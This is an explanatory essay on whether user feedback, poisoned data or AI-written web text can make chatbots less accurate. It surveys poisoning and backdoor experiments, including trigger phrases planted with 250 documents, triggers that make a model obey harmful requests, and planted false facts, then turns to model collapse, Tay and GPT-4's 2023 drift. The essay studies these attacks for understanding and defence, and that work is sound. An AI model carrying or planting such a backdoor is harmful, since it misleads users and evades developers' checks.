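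In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated replies. The attacker supplied 200 of these, all about an imaginary animal called the wag, and the other 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary preference data. The researchers then asked the model to choose between a statement describing the wag as a real animal and one denying that it exists.

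Before the training, the model chose the false statement 5 percent of the time. (An earlier version of the paper also gave this figure as 0.05 percent.) Afterwards it did so 51 percent of the time, or 65 percent when the attacker's prompts had included a question about wags. Its score on a short version of MMLU stayed around 60 percent, so a routine test of general knowledge would not have revealed the attack.

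The effect nearly disappeared when the researchers asked what a wag was. The model kept giving its old answer even after training on 5,000 examples, 2,000 of them false. With 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, it gave a false answer 16 percent of the time. The *LLM Hypnosis* poster reports lower figures for open questions, also with large amounts of data: 11 percent for imaginary animals and 8 percent for false financial news. Students mostly ask open questions, so these figures are a better guide than the 65 percent to what they would see.

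Computer code was an exception. Two hundred bad examples were enough to make the model leave out a standard security check in 60 percent of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it accept a new fact. That is slightly worrying in the case of the seasons, because any large model's pretraining text contains the distance theory many times, usually alongside a correction.

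The false news included an invented one-day fall of 9 percent in the American stock market. The model chose the false statement 34 percent of the time with no poisoning and 81 percent when 200 of 2,000 examples were poisoned. An earlier version of the paper reports 85 percent for 1,000 poisoned examples mixed with 2,000 clean ones, and 73 percent for 1,000 mixed with 10,000 clean ones. The latest version describes the 73 percent result as one poisoned example for every 100 clean ones, which would mean about 100 poisoned examples rather than 1,000. Either way, 73 percent is more than twice the rate without poisoning.

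Ordinary feedback did little to dilute the attack because it was about other things. In the terms of the earlier calculation with mistaken raters, *e* was 1 for questions about wags, since only the attacker rated them. If the subject were real, other users would presumably rate some replies about it correctly. The experiment also kept all the attacker's ratings, with no filter for hundreds of similar prompts from one account. With DPO, another common form of preference training, the figure for two-option questions was only 11 percent. That looks much weaker than the main result, though Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

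### A rare phrase and 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining instead in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the ordinary text.

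Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, then a rare trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise, without teaching it any false facts.

To measure success, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p* over the tokens)

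The researchers compared the perplexity of what a model wrote with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 percent for a 13-billion-weight model. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this didn't protect them. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

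Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether they made up 0.1 or 5 percent of the data. When they fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made hardly any difference.

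The evidence is mixed on whether planted behaviour lasts. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German, and the researchers' pretraining attacks did not survive later fine-tuning. However, the researchers cite earlier work in which a gibberish attack did survive fine-tuning.

Planting more complicated behaviour seems to take more poisoned text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted triggers meant to affect models that act as agents. When poisoned text made up 0.01 percent of the training data or less, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts by the end of training. Each test used a single training run, so the exact figure could easily differ in another.

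### Count and share

The 250 documents had no competition. Ordinary web pages don't contain the trigger phrase, so training on more of them gives the model no examples of normal text following it. What matters is therefore the false share of the text about the same phrase or subject:

false share = false documents / (false documents + correct documents)

The table applies this to 250 false documents on three subjects, using invented numbers of correct documents. The last column shows the effect of the developer doubling the amount of ordinary text.

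| Subject | Correct documents | False share | False share with twice as much ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare trigger phrase | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| The author of a minor poem | 50 | 83% | 71% |
| The cause of the seasons | 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.12% |

Every document containing the secret trigger phrase is false, however large the collection grows, while a larger collection includes more correct explanations of the seasons. Two hundred and fifty wrong essays about the seasons would therefore be a much weaker attack than 250 documents with the trigger phrase, and nothing in Souly and colleagues' results suggests that the essays would overturn the correct explanation.

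The false share can't be the whole explanation, because it would also have been 100 percent with 100 documents, and they failed. A model needs to train on something a certain number of times before learning it. Souly and colleagues suspect that success depends on the number of separate training updates containing poisoned text, since packing many poisoned examples into one update made each less effective. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset the small dampening effect of extra clean text.

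People must therefore repeat an error often enough for the model to learn it, and correct text on the same subject must not outweigh it. The trigger phrase meets the second condition automatically, but a false fact usually doesn't.

### False facts without a trigger

Medical misinformation is more like a student's mistake than gibberish is, because it needs no secret phrase to take effect. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced a small part of The Pile, a public collection of training text, with false medical claims. Replacing only 0.001 percent of the tokens made models more likely to produce harmful medical statements, according to clinicians who judged the writing without knowing which model had produced it. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests.

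In a collection of 100 billion tokens, 0.001 percent is a million tokens, or several novels' worth of text. That can be a large share of what the collection contains on one subject. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile and found that those related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. A thousand false articles would make up much more of the text about a rarely mentioned medicine than of the text about strokes.

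Training a model on false statements after pretraining can override even a very well-known fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight pretrained models on text with about 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Control models received the same text with the correct capitals. The poisoned models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 96 to 100 percent of direct comparisons.

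This is a serious objection to the reassuring last row of the table. The models had been trained on an enormous number of statements that Paris is the capital of France, but that was earlier, in pretraining. The later training text had false statements where the control text had true ones. Companies probably also use many chats at a late stage, in fine-tuning or preference training, so the correct text from pretraining may protect a model less than its volume suggests. For the same thing to happen with the seasons, though, a company would have to train on perhaps a thousand replies that give the distance theory and hardly any that give the tilt.

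The false capitals also influenced the models less in a question-and-answer game than in direct comparisons. Tian and Rizoiu had each model answer seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four listed cities. A fixed rule then used the answers to choose one of eight cities. Qwen3.5-9B preferred the false capital in 99.6 percent of direct comparisons, but its answers led to the false capital in only 2.7 percent of games, compared with 0.3 percent for the control model. The other models showed the same gap to varying degrees. Poisoning could also cause errors with no obvious link to the planted claim. Gemma-2-9B's answers led to the right city in 88 percent of games after truthful training and 62 percent after false training, and most of the extra mistakes were cities that the false statements had not named for that country.

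After training on the false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.4 percentage points lower on MMLU than before. The control model, which had trained only on true capitals, lost almost as much, and the 0.3-point difference between the two was small enough to be chance. Most of the loss came from the extra training itself, which made the model forget some of what it knew, rather than from the false statements.

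False text added a little at a time may have no visible effect at first and then a sudden one. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) also trained existing models further on false facts and found that the models' answers changed in abrupt steps. One model that had consistently answered "puck" to a question began to answer "ball" when asked directly. When all the new text was false, the answers shifted visibly after about 100,000 tokens. So even if a company's small test shows no effect, a somewhat larger amount of bad data could still do harm.

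Opinions about brands are easier to plant than facts, since there is no established answer to whether Citroën is better than Renault. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added short comments favouring one of two companies to pretraining text. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

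| Model with 1.3 billion weights | No poison | 0.001% of tokens poisoned | 0.1% of tokens poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| After fine-tuning as a chatbot | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

Using a hundred times as much poison less than doubled the effect. Fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of the effect, but it worked less well in smaller models. About 40 percent of the effect remained in the smallest model, which had 65 million weights. This trend is encouraging because the chatbots that students use are far larger than any model in this experiment, although brand preferences may fade more easily than facts.

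Even the smallest dose was much larger than 250 short comments. The 1.3-billion-weight model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the smallest dose, 0.001 percent, was about 520,000 tokens. That equals about 10,000 comments of roughly 50 tokens each.

### Attackers and mistaken students

Students' mistakes can also end up in training data, but they differ from an attack in four ways that matter here.

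| | A deliberate attacker | Mistaken students |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeats one claim hundreds or thousands of times | Usually make a given mistake a few times each |
| Coordination | Makes every example support the same claim | Make varied mistakes, apart from common misconceptions |
| Selection | Sends only false examples and approves only false replies | Also write correct statements and approve correct replies |
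| Competing evidence | Can pick a phrase or subject with almost no correct text | Mostly study subjects with plenty of it |

Students would find it hard to match the attacker's repetition by rating replies. If they rated as rarely as Meta's users gave hearts, about once in a thousand messages, the chatbot would have to endorse the distance theory about 200,000 times to get 200 approvals. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might conceivably do that in time. But it would give the correct explanation far more often over the same period, and users would approve many of those replies too.

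Public comments are another route, and Graf and colleagues estimated how often one would reach a training set. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4 percent of them. They then replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with planted ones, so as not to post anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the software that developers of an open model had used to prepare their data. The overall chance for a page was

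P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages. Automated software can do that, though site owners' defences might block more of the posts than the estimate allows for. Commercial developers' filters may also differ from the open ones used in this test.

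A student who comments on a web page has found one that accepts comments, so the 0.034 no longer applies. Pages with ordinary comments also passed the filters slightly more often than those with planted ones (7.2 percent). If the crawler collects the page, the student's comment has about a 5 percent chance of reaching the training set. If thirty students each posted the distance theory on a different page, one or two of the posts would probably get through. The training set would also contain much more text about the seasons, most of it correct.

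Coordination matters even when the number of false examples is the same. Two hundred approvals of the same false answer push the model's weights in a consistent direction, unlike approvals of scattered errors in algebra, spelling and history. None of the poisoning experiments suggests that such scattered errors add up to a false belief.

Common misconceptions come closest to an attack because they lead many pupils to make the same error without coordinating. But an attacker can also choose a subject with little competing evidence, whereas a shared misconception concerns such a subject only by chance.

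### A shared mistake about an obscure subject

Tian and Rizoiu tested something close to this with a real rumour. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Many who shared the story presumably believed it.

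The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the false posts, on corrected versions of the posts, or on neutral text. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. The models trained on the false posts reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the wrong number, 183, so a check that searched for it would have missed the other eight.

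In a further experiment, the legal wording mattered more than the number. Passages that said "arrests for arson" but gave the correct figure of 24 led to false claims of arson arrests in 58 percent of answers. Passages that gave the figure as 183 but correctly described charges rather than arrests led to none. A student's essay with correct figures could do similar harm if it misstated what they counted.

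The false posts made up 1.76 percent of the text in this round of training, a far higher share than a rumour would normally have in a commercial model's data. The experiment shows that a hundred repetitions of a real shared error can be enough in a small, late round of training, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to chatbots.

A school example could meet all four premises. Suppose a popular worksheet names the wrong author for a minor poem, and 3,000 pupils a year ask a chatbot about it from home accounts that allow training. About 20 web pages name the right author. The chatbot knows little about the poem, so it often accepts the name the pupil gives and repeats it in its reply, where loss masking offers no protection.

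If the company trained on a tenth of these chats, it would use 300. If the chatbot had accepted the wrong author in two thirds of those, 200 replies would contain the error. Even if the other 100 replies were correct, the false share would be 200 out of 320, or 63 percent. The company probably wouldn't notice, because few tests include minor poems.

These figures are invented but plausible, and 200 is also the number of poisoned examples in Hillel and colleagues' main experiment. Judging by that experiment, the next model might well choose the wrong author if a pupil offered it both names. Whether it would give the wrong name in answer to an open question is much less certain, since 200 examples about the wag did not make the model do so.

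Obscure subjects may also be less vulnerable than the false-share calculation implies. Churina and colleagues gave models equal exposure to false versions of different facts and found that the models' probabilities shifted less on specialised or time-specific facts than on common, concrete ones, possibly because models strongly favour the right answer on a common fact, which leaves its probability further to fall. But the study measured how far the probabilities moved, not how easily the answer changed. On a specialised fact, the right answer may have only a small lead to begin with, so a smaller shift could still reverse it.

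A mistake must appear many times in the training data before a model learns it. Errors about obscure subjects are also unlikely to be repeated that often because few people discuss them, while a subject that thousands of people discuss usually attracts some who know better. The main exceptions are mistakes with a common source, such as a widely used worksheet, and rumours that spread before anyone has published a correction.

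If the old model named the right author 10 percent of the time, the new one could lose at most 10 percentage points of accuracy on that question. The harm to pupils might be greater than that loss, because a chatbot that used to hedge or vary its answers could begin to give the same wrong name consistently.

More training on other subjects might not repair the error. In one set of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, Qwen models began 121 of 165 answers with a false capital, and 146 after further training on text that left out the countries concerned. Training on true statements worked much better. After it, models that had learned false capitals in place of true ones again favored the right capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons. But in games where they had to choose the right city from eight, those models succeeded only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models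 that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4 percent after the same training, and corrected models that had seen the false statements only beside the true ones scored 82.7 percent.

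## Whether poor text and AI-written text spoil later models

The slowest way for a student's work to reach a later model is through the public web. The student publishes an essay on a class blog, and a developer may later include the page in a new model's pretraining data.

Text can be false, it can be shallow or badly written, and it can be written by a chatbot. These problems can occur separately, though people tend to lump them together as bad data. For example, a badly spelled paragraph can still give the right cause of the seasons. Most experiments vary only one of the three, so a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

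### How rare facts disappear

If each new model learned only from text written by the previous model, rare facts would gradually vanish. Suppose a collection holds 100 sentences, and one of them names the author of a minor poem. A model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes 100 new sentences, each with a 1 percent chance of naming the author. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. In that case, no later model could learn the name.

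If the name does come up once, the next round carries the same 37 percent risk. If it happens to come up twice, the risk falls to 13 percent. Over many rounds, the losses add up:

| Rounds of copying | Chance that the author's name has gone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

A fact that appears in ten of the 100 sentences is much safer, with a 0.003 percent chance of vanishing in the first round. The model in this example makes no errors, so the losses come only from chance. Whether a sentence is true doesn't affect its odds of being lost, so a pupil's one-off mistake would disappear as easily as the poet's name.

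Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They show that with endless copying, one item eventually replaces all the others, and that each item's chance of being the one to remain equals its original share. In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences about tilt and 50 about distance, only the distance theory would remain 4.8 percent of the time. But it would take about 400 rounds on average for either explanation to replace the other, and no company is going to train 400 models in a row, each only on the previous one's output.

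Real models also add their own errors because they learn imperfectly. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia text. They had it write a continuation of every passage, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. The first model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text was 34. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

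This experiment varied who wrote the text, and none of the text was deliberately made false or shallow. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia's wording rather than how often it answers questions correctly.

### Keeping the old text

Publishing a new page doesn't remove the old ones from the web, so it is unrealistic to assume that new text will completely replace the old training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the data and adding to it. They trained sequences of small models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. When the stories written by each model replaced the previous collection, the next model was worse at predicting stories like the originals. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, later models did as well as the first or better.

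Adding text instead of replacing it also gives later models more to train on, which might have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues checked this by letting the replacement collections grow to the same size, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping a fixed starting collection protected the models, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written its "real" stories.

They also proved a result for a much simpler kind of model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If *c* is the error after the first round, the error after *n* rounds is

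replacing: *c* × *n*

adding: at most *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

After ten rounds, the error is 10*c* with replacement but at most 1.55*c* with addition. With addition, it stays below 1.65*c* no matter how many rounds follow.

In the poem example, keeping the original 100 sentences ensures that the author's name doesn't disappear. But if nine batches of new text all left it out, it would appear only once in 1,000 sentences, which may be too rare for a model to learn it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that even models trained on error-free text make mistakes, particularly about facts that appear only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

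AI-written data can harm models without making them collapse. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests with images of faces, adding data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses seemed to drop out. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that the last model in such a sequence can be worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026), a review, describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent of AI-written data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the same result as a floor below which the error can't fall, though its own analysis finds that AI-written data can sometimes help. Such a floor limits future progress but is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' ceiling on the error.

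The largest practical test gave mixed results. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion weights each, on different mixtures of web pages and AI-written text. Some of the AI-written text was rewritten web pages, and some was new textbook chapters that a model wrote from keywords and outlines.

Models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction score 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with large amounts of data. Training only on the invented textbooks gave notably worse results than training only on web text. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds stayed behind.

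Notes that a pupil asks a chatbot to tidy up are something like the rewritten pages, while an essay written entirely by the chatbot is closer to the textbooks. The comparison is loose, because Kang and colleagues controlled the prompts and trained only one generation of models. They also scored the models on how well they predicted text, so a rewritten page that kept a pupil's mistake could still have improved the score.

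### How much of the web is AI-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24 percent of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, going back to 2019, and corrected for AI detectors' mistakes. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10 percent of English-language pages in July. The gap is likely because the second study reported one detector's results without such a correction, and because the two studies selected and weighted pages differently. Language doesn't explain it, since AI text is more common in English.

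The share is higher among new pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers newly published websites, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports the company Graphite's figures for new articles.

| Source | Pages counted | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% |
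| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Axios | New English-language articles, early 2025 to early 2026 | About half |

The study in the third row covers a small part of the web. Pew Research Center, which published it, found a publication date on only 10 to 15 percent of pages.

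This is far from the replacement experiments, in which all the text was AI-written. But Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that rate, half of all pages would contain such text by late 2029. Developers can also use archives from before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI-written text.

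How much AI-written text developers collect also depends on which sites they use. The share with signs of AI authorship was 11.6 percent on the sites best connected to the rest of the web and 27.5 percent on the least connected ones, such as small businesses' and personal sites. Bestvater and colleagues found such signs on about 1 percent of pages on .edu sites, most of which belong to American colleges. A pupil's blog is more likely to be among the poorly connected sites, which developers can leave out or give less weight.

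The growth of AI-written text has not measurably made the web less accurate so far. Dolezal and colleagues compared monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025 and found no significant link between the amount of AI-written text and the rate of false statements, although most Americans they surveyed expected one. With only 33 months to compare, they could have missed a small effect. They did find that AI-written sites were more similar to each other in meaning, which is a milder form of the loss of variety in model collapse. The average similarity score of these sites was a third higher than that of other sites.

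### Training on shallow posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, varied how shallow the text was. They further trained four open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on posts from Twitter/X. They defined junk in two ways. Under the first, junk posts were short and very popular, while control posts were long and had no likes, replies or reposts. For the second, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by content and marked clickbait, exaggerated claims and conspiracy theories as junk, so this definition mixes some falsehood with the shallowness.

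The table shows Llama 3 8B's scores on a school science test, where the model reasons before answering, and on a test of finding information in long texts.

| Share of junk | Science test, short popular posts as junk | Long texts, short popular posts as junk | Science test, junk by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 |
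| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 |
| No training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 |

Training only on junk posts clearly hurt performance, but when a fifth of the posts were junk, the results were almost the same as with control posts alone. When GPT-4o-mini chose the junk, even a mix with 80 percent junk did no harm on the science test. Training on the long, unpopular control posts also lowered the science score, from 77.2 to 72.1, so part of the loss came from training on posts of any kind.

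The model gave most of its wrong answers without first working through the problem. It seems to have learned to answer briefly more than it learned false facts about science, though training on clean material didn't easily undo this. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the junk-trained model on up to 50,000 examples of good answers, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired models still scored 17.3 points below the original on the science test, compared with 20 before the repair, and 9 points below it on long texts, compared with 22.9.

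A revised version of the paper calls the work a pilot study and limits its conclusions to Twitter/X. The junk text was also added at the end of training with little other text mixed in, whereas a company's pretraining data combines posts with books, articles and many other kinds of text. Pupils' essays are also a poor match for the junk, because under the first definition a 300-word essay that nobody liked or shared would have counted as control data.

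*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) is the closest thing to a rebuttal, although it didn't repeat the Twitter/X experiment. It compared models trained from scratch on samples of Common Crawl, with and without standard quality filters. The strictest filter kept only 2.1 percent of the text. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million weights did better on the unfiltered text if they trained on it for long enough.

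They then added documents with the words in random order. Given enough training, a model with 330 million weights improved even when there were twice as many scrambled tokens as ordinary ones. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", so a model can learn something from it. By the same reasoning, a clumsy but correct essay on the seasons is likely to help a large model more than it harms it.

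This doesn't mean companies should stop filtering now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would beat training on text selected by a standard filter only with about 10^30 computing operations, some 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite. They also used pages from before 2023, which contain little AI-written text, and they say it's unclear whether such text would do harm.

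### False statements in good and bad prose

Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false text. They expect a model to learn "The capital of France is Copenhagen" if it reads the claim often enough, and Tian and Rizoiu's results with planted capitals support this. Mohri and colleagues find the web reassuring because it rarely contradicts textbook answers. For a sample of test questions, they searched Common Crawl for matching keywords and had GPT-5 mini judge the pages. On astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it, a ratio of about 14 to 1. The ratio was 12 to 1 for medical genetics, and no pages contradicted the answers on world religions. Despite these averages, pages repeating a misconception could still outnumber correct ones on individual questions.

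Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, varied the kind of falsehood while keeping its quantity fixed. He trained small models on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave it 59 percent, although smaller models did not favor it. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct solution got 48.8 percent, so the model did not favor the truth. One narrower false rule got slightly less probability than the correct solution.

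So training can weaken scattered errors even when they are as common as the right answers. The main protection against a shared misconception is that correct text outnumbers it. Longer training may not help much. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that models don't steadily get better during pretraining at telling what is true from what only sounds true.

The style of a false statement also affects how readily a model learns it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 7B on contradictory biographies of invented people. When a newspaper-style text and a social media post disagreed, the model favoured the newspaper's version 60.7 percent of the time. It favoured well-spelled text over badly spelled text 59.5 percent of the time. In a test of models of different sizes, the larger ones favoured newspaper style more strongly. A pupil's misspelled,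 chatty post about the seasons would therefore influence a model somewhat less than a textbook passage.

Quality filters may remove the post before training, but not because it's wrong. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. The articles scored lower than professional news, and writing in the first or second person lowered the score further. The filter's scores didn't match ratings of news sources' factual reliability. Companies have probably replaced that filter since.

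If a chatbot polishes the post but keeps the distance theory, the page is more likely to pass a style filter, and a model may learn more from it. None of these experiments tested false content in AI-written prose.

Chatbots can also lead many people to make the same error. If thirty pupils ask the same chatbot who wrote a minor poem and it gives them all the same wrong name, thirty class blogs could repeat that name in clear, formal English. Without the chatbot, the pupils would probably have guessed different names.

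## Whether deployed chatbots have become less accurate

Experiments show how wrong input can harm a model under chosen conditions, but not whether it has harmed a chatbot in public use. Some deployed chatbots have clearly got worse for a time. Users' input contributed to two of the best-known cases, Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025, but neither company reported a measured fall in factual accuracy. Researchers did measure accuracy in a third case, GPT-4 in 2023, but found no evidence that users had caused the change. None of these cases shows ordinary users' honest mistakes making a chatbot less accurate for everyone else.

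That is only weak evidence that it never happens. Outsiders can test a chatbot's answers, but they can't see which training examples shaped them. A company that discovered such an effect might also fix it without telling anyone.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Tay predates the large language models behind today's chatbots, but people still cite it as proof that users can corrupt a chatbot.

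Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The company had built filters and stress-tested Tay, but admitted a "critical oversight" about this kind of attack. It didn't say what the vulnerability was. In an earlier statement, quoted in DW's *A racist machine*, Microsoft said users had abused Tay's "commenting skills".

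Anyone who told Tay "repeat after me" could make it post whatever they typed next (Walker, 2016, *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*). The Verge's reporter searched Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written, according to the text reproduced by Zeus News. A program can do this without learning anything. In 2015, Coca-Cola ran a bot that simply reposted fans' messages, and Gawker Media got it to post extracts from *Mein Kampf* (Fortune, 2016).

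Other tweets are harder to explain. When a user asked during an unremarkable conversation whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay might have learned this from other users or assembled it from text that Microsoft had supplied. Some learning is plausible because Microsoft had expected Tay to improve through conversation. But according to Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, it was unclear how much Tay had learned from its abusers, and Microsoft's statement didn't settle the question.

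Tay is weak evidence about what happens when a pupil makes a mistake, because its abusers worked together and acted deliberately. Nobody compared its factual answers before and after the attack, so any loss of accuracy was never measured. If Tay did learn from one user and repeat the lesson to another within hours, a chatbot with fixed weights could do the same only if the two users shared a memory or a searchable document.

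### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In July 2023, a study appeared to confirm many users' suspicion that ChatGPT had become worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They asked each version whether 500 different numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent between the two versions, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent.

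All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The March version often listed the divisors it should try, then gave an answer without trying them.

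A fixed habit of answering can produce almost any score, depending on the questions:

| Habit | Score on 500 primes | Score on 500 composites | Score on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A model that switched from usually calling numbers prime to usually calling them composite would seem to become much less accurate when tested on primes, even though it had never been able to tell primes from composites.

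Chen and colleagues later revised their paper to include composite numbers. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 percent in March to 51 percent in June, about the same as a coin toss. That drop is much smaller than the widely reported one. The March figure is also higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's test would suggest. They left out composites with a factor below 30, whereas a random selection includes many even numbers, which are easy to recognize as composite. The March version could probably identify some of these easier composites.

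The June version had mostly stopped showing its work. Its average reply to the original 500 questions was under 4 characters, down from 821 in March. The revised paper suggests how much this mattered through a second task, counting "happy" numbers, which eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 83.6 percent right in March and 35.2 percent in June. Without that instruction, its score rose slightly, from 27 to 32 percent. Nearly all the loss therefore occurred because the instruction no longer helped.

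Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as a change in behaviour rather than in capability. Pretraining gives a model most of its abilities, and companies rarely repeat it because it takes months. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects which abilities the model uses. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less concede that this distinction doesn't help a pupil who gets a wrong answer, but it does help identify the cause. If users had taught GPT-4 false facts about prime numbers, we would expect it to make wrong claims about particular numbers, but that would not obviously explain why it stopped showing its working.

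The study's other results were mixed. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70 percent of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52 percent in March, so the code itself had improved.

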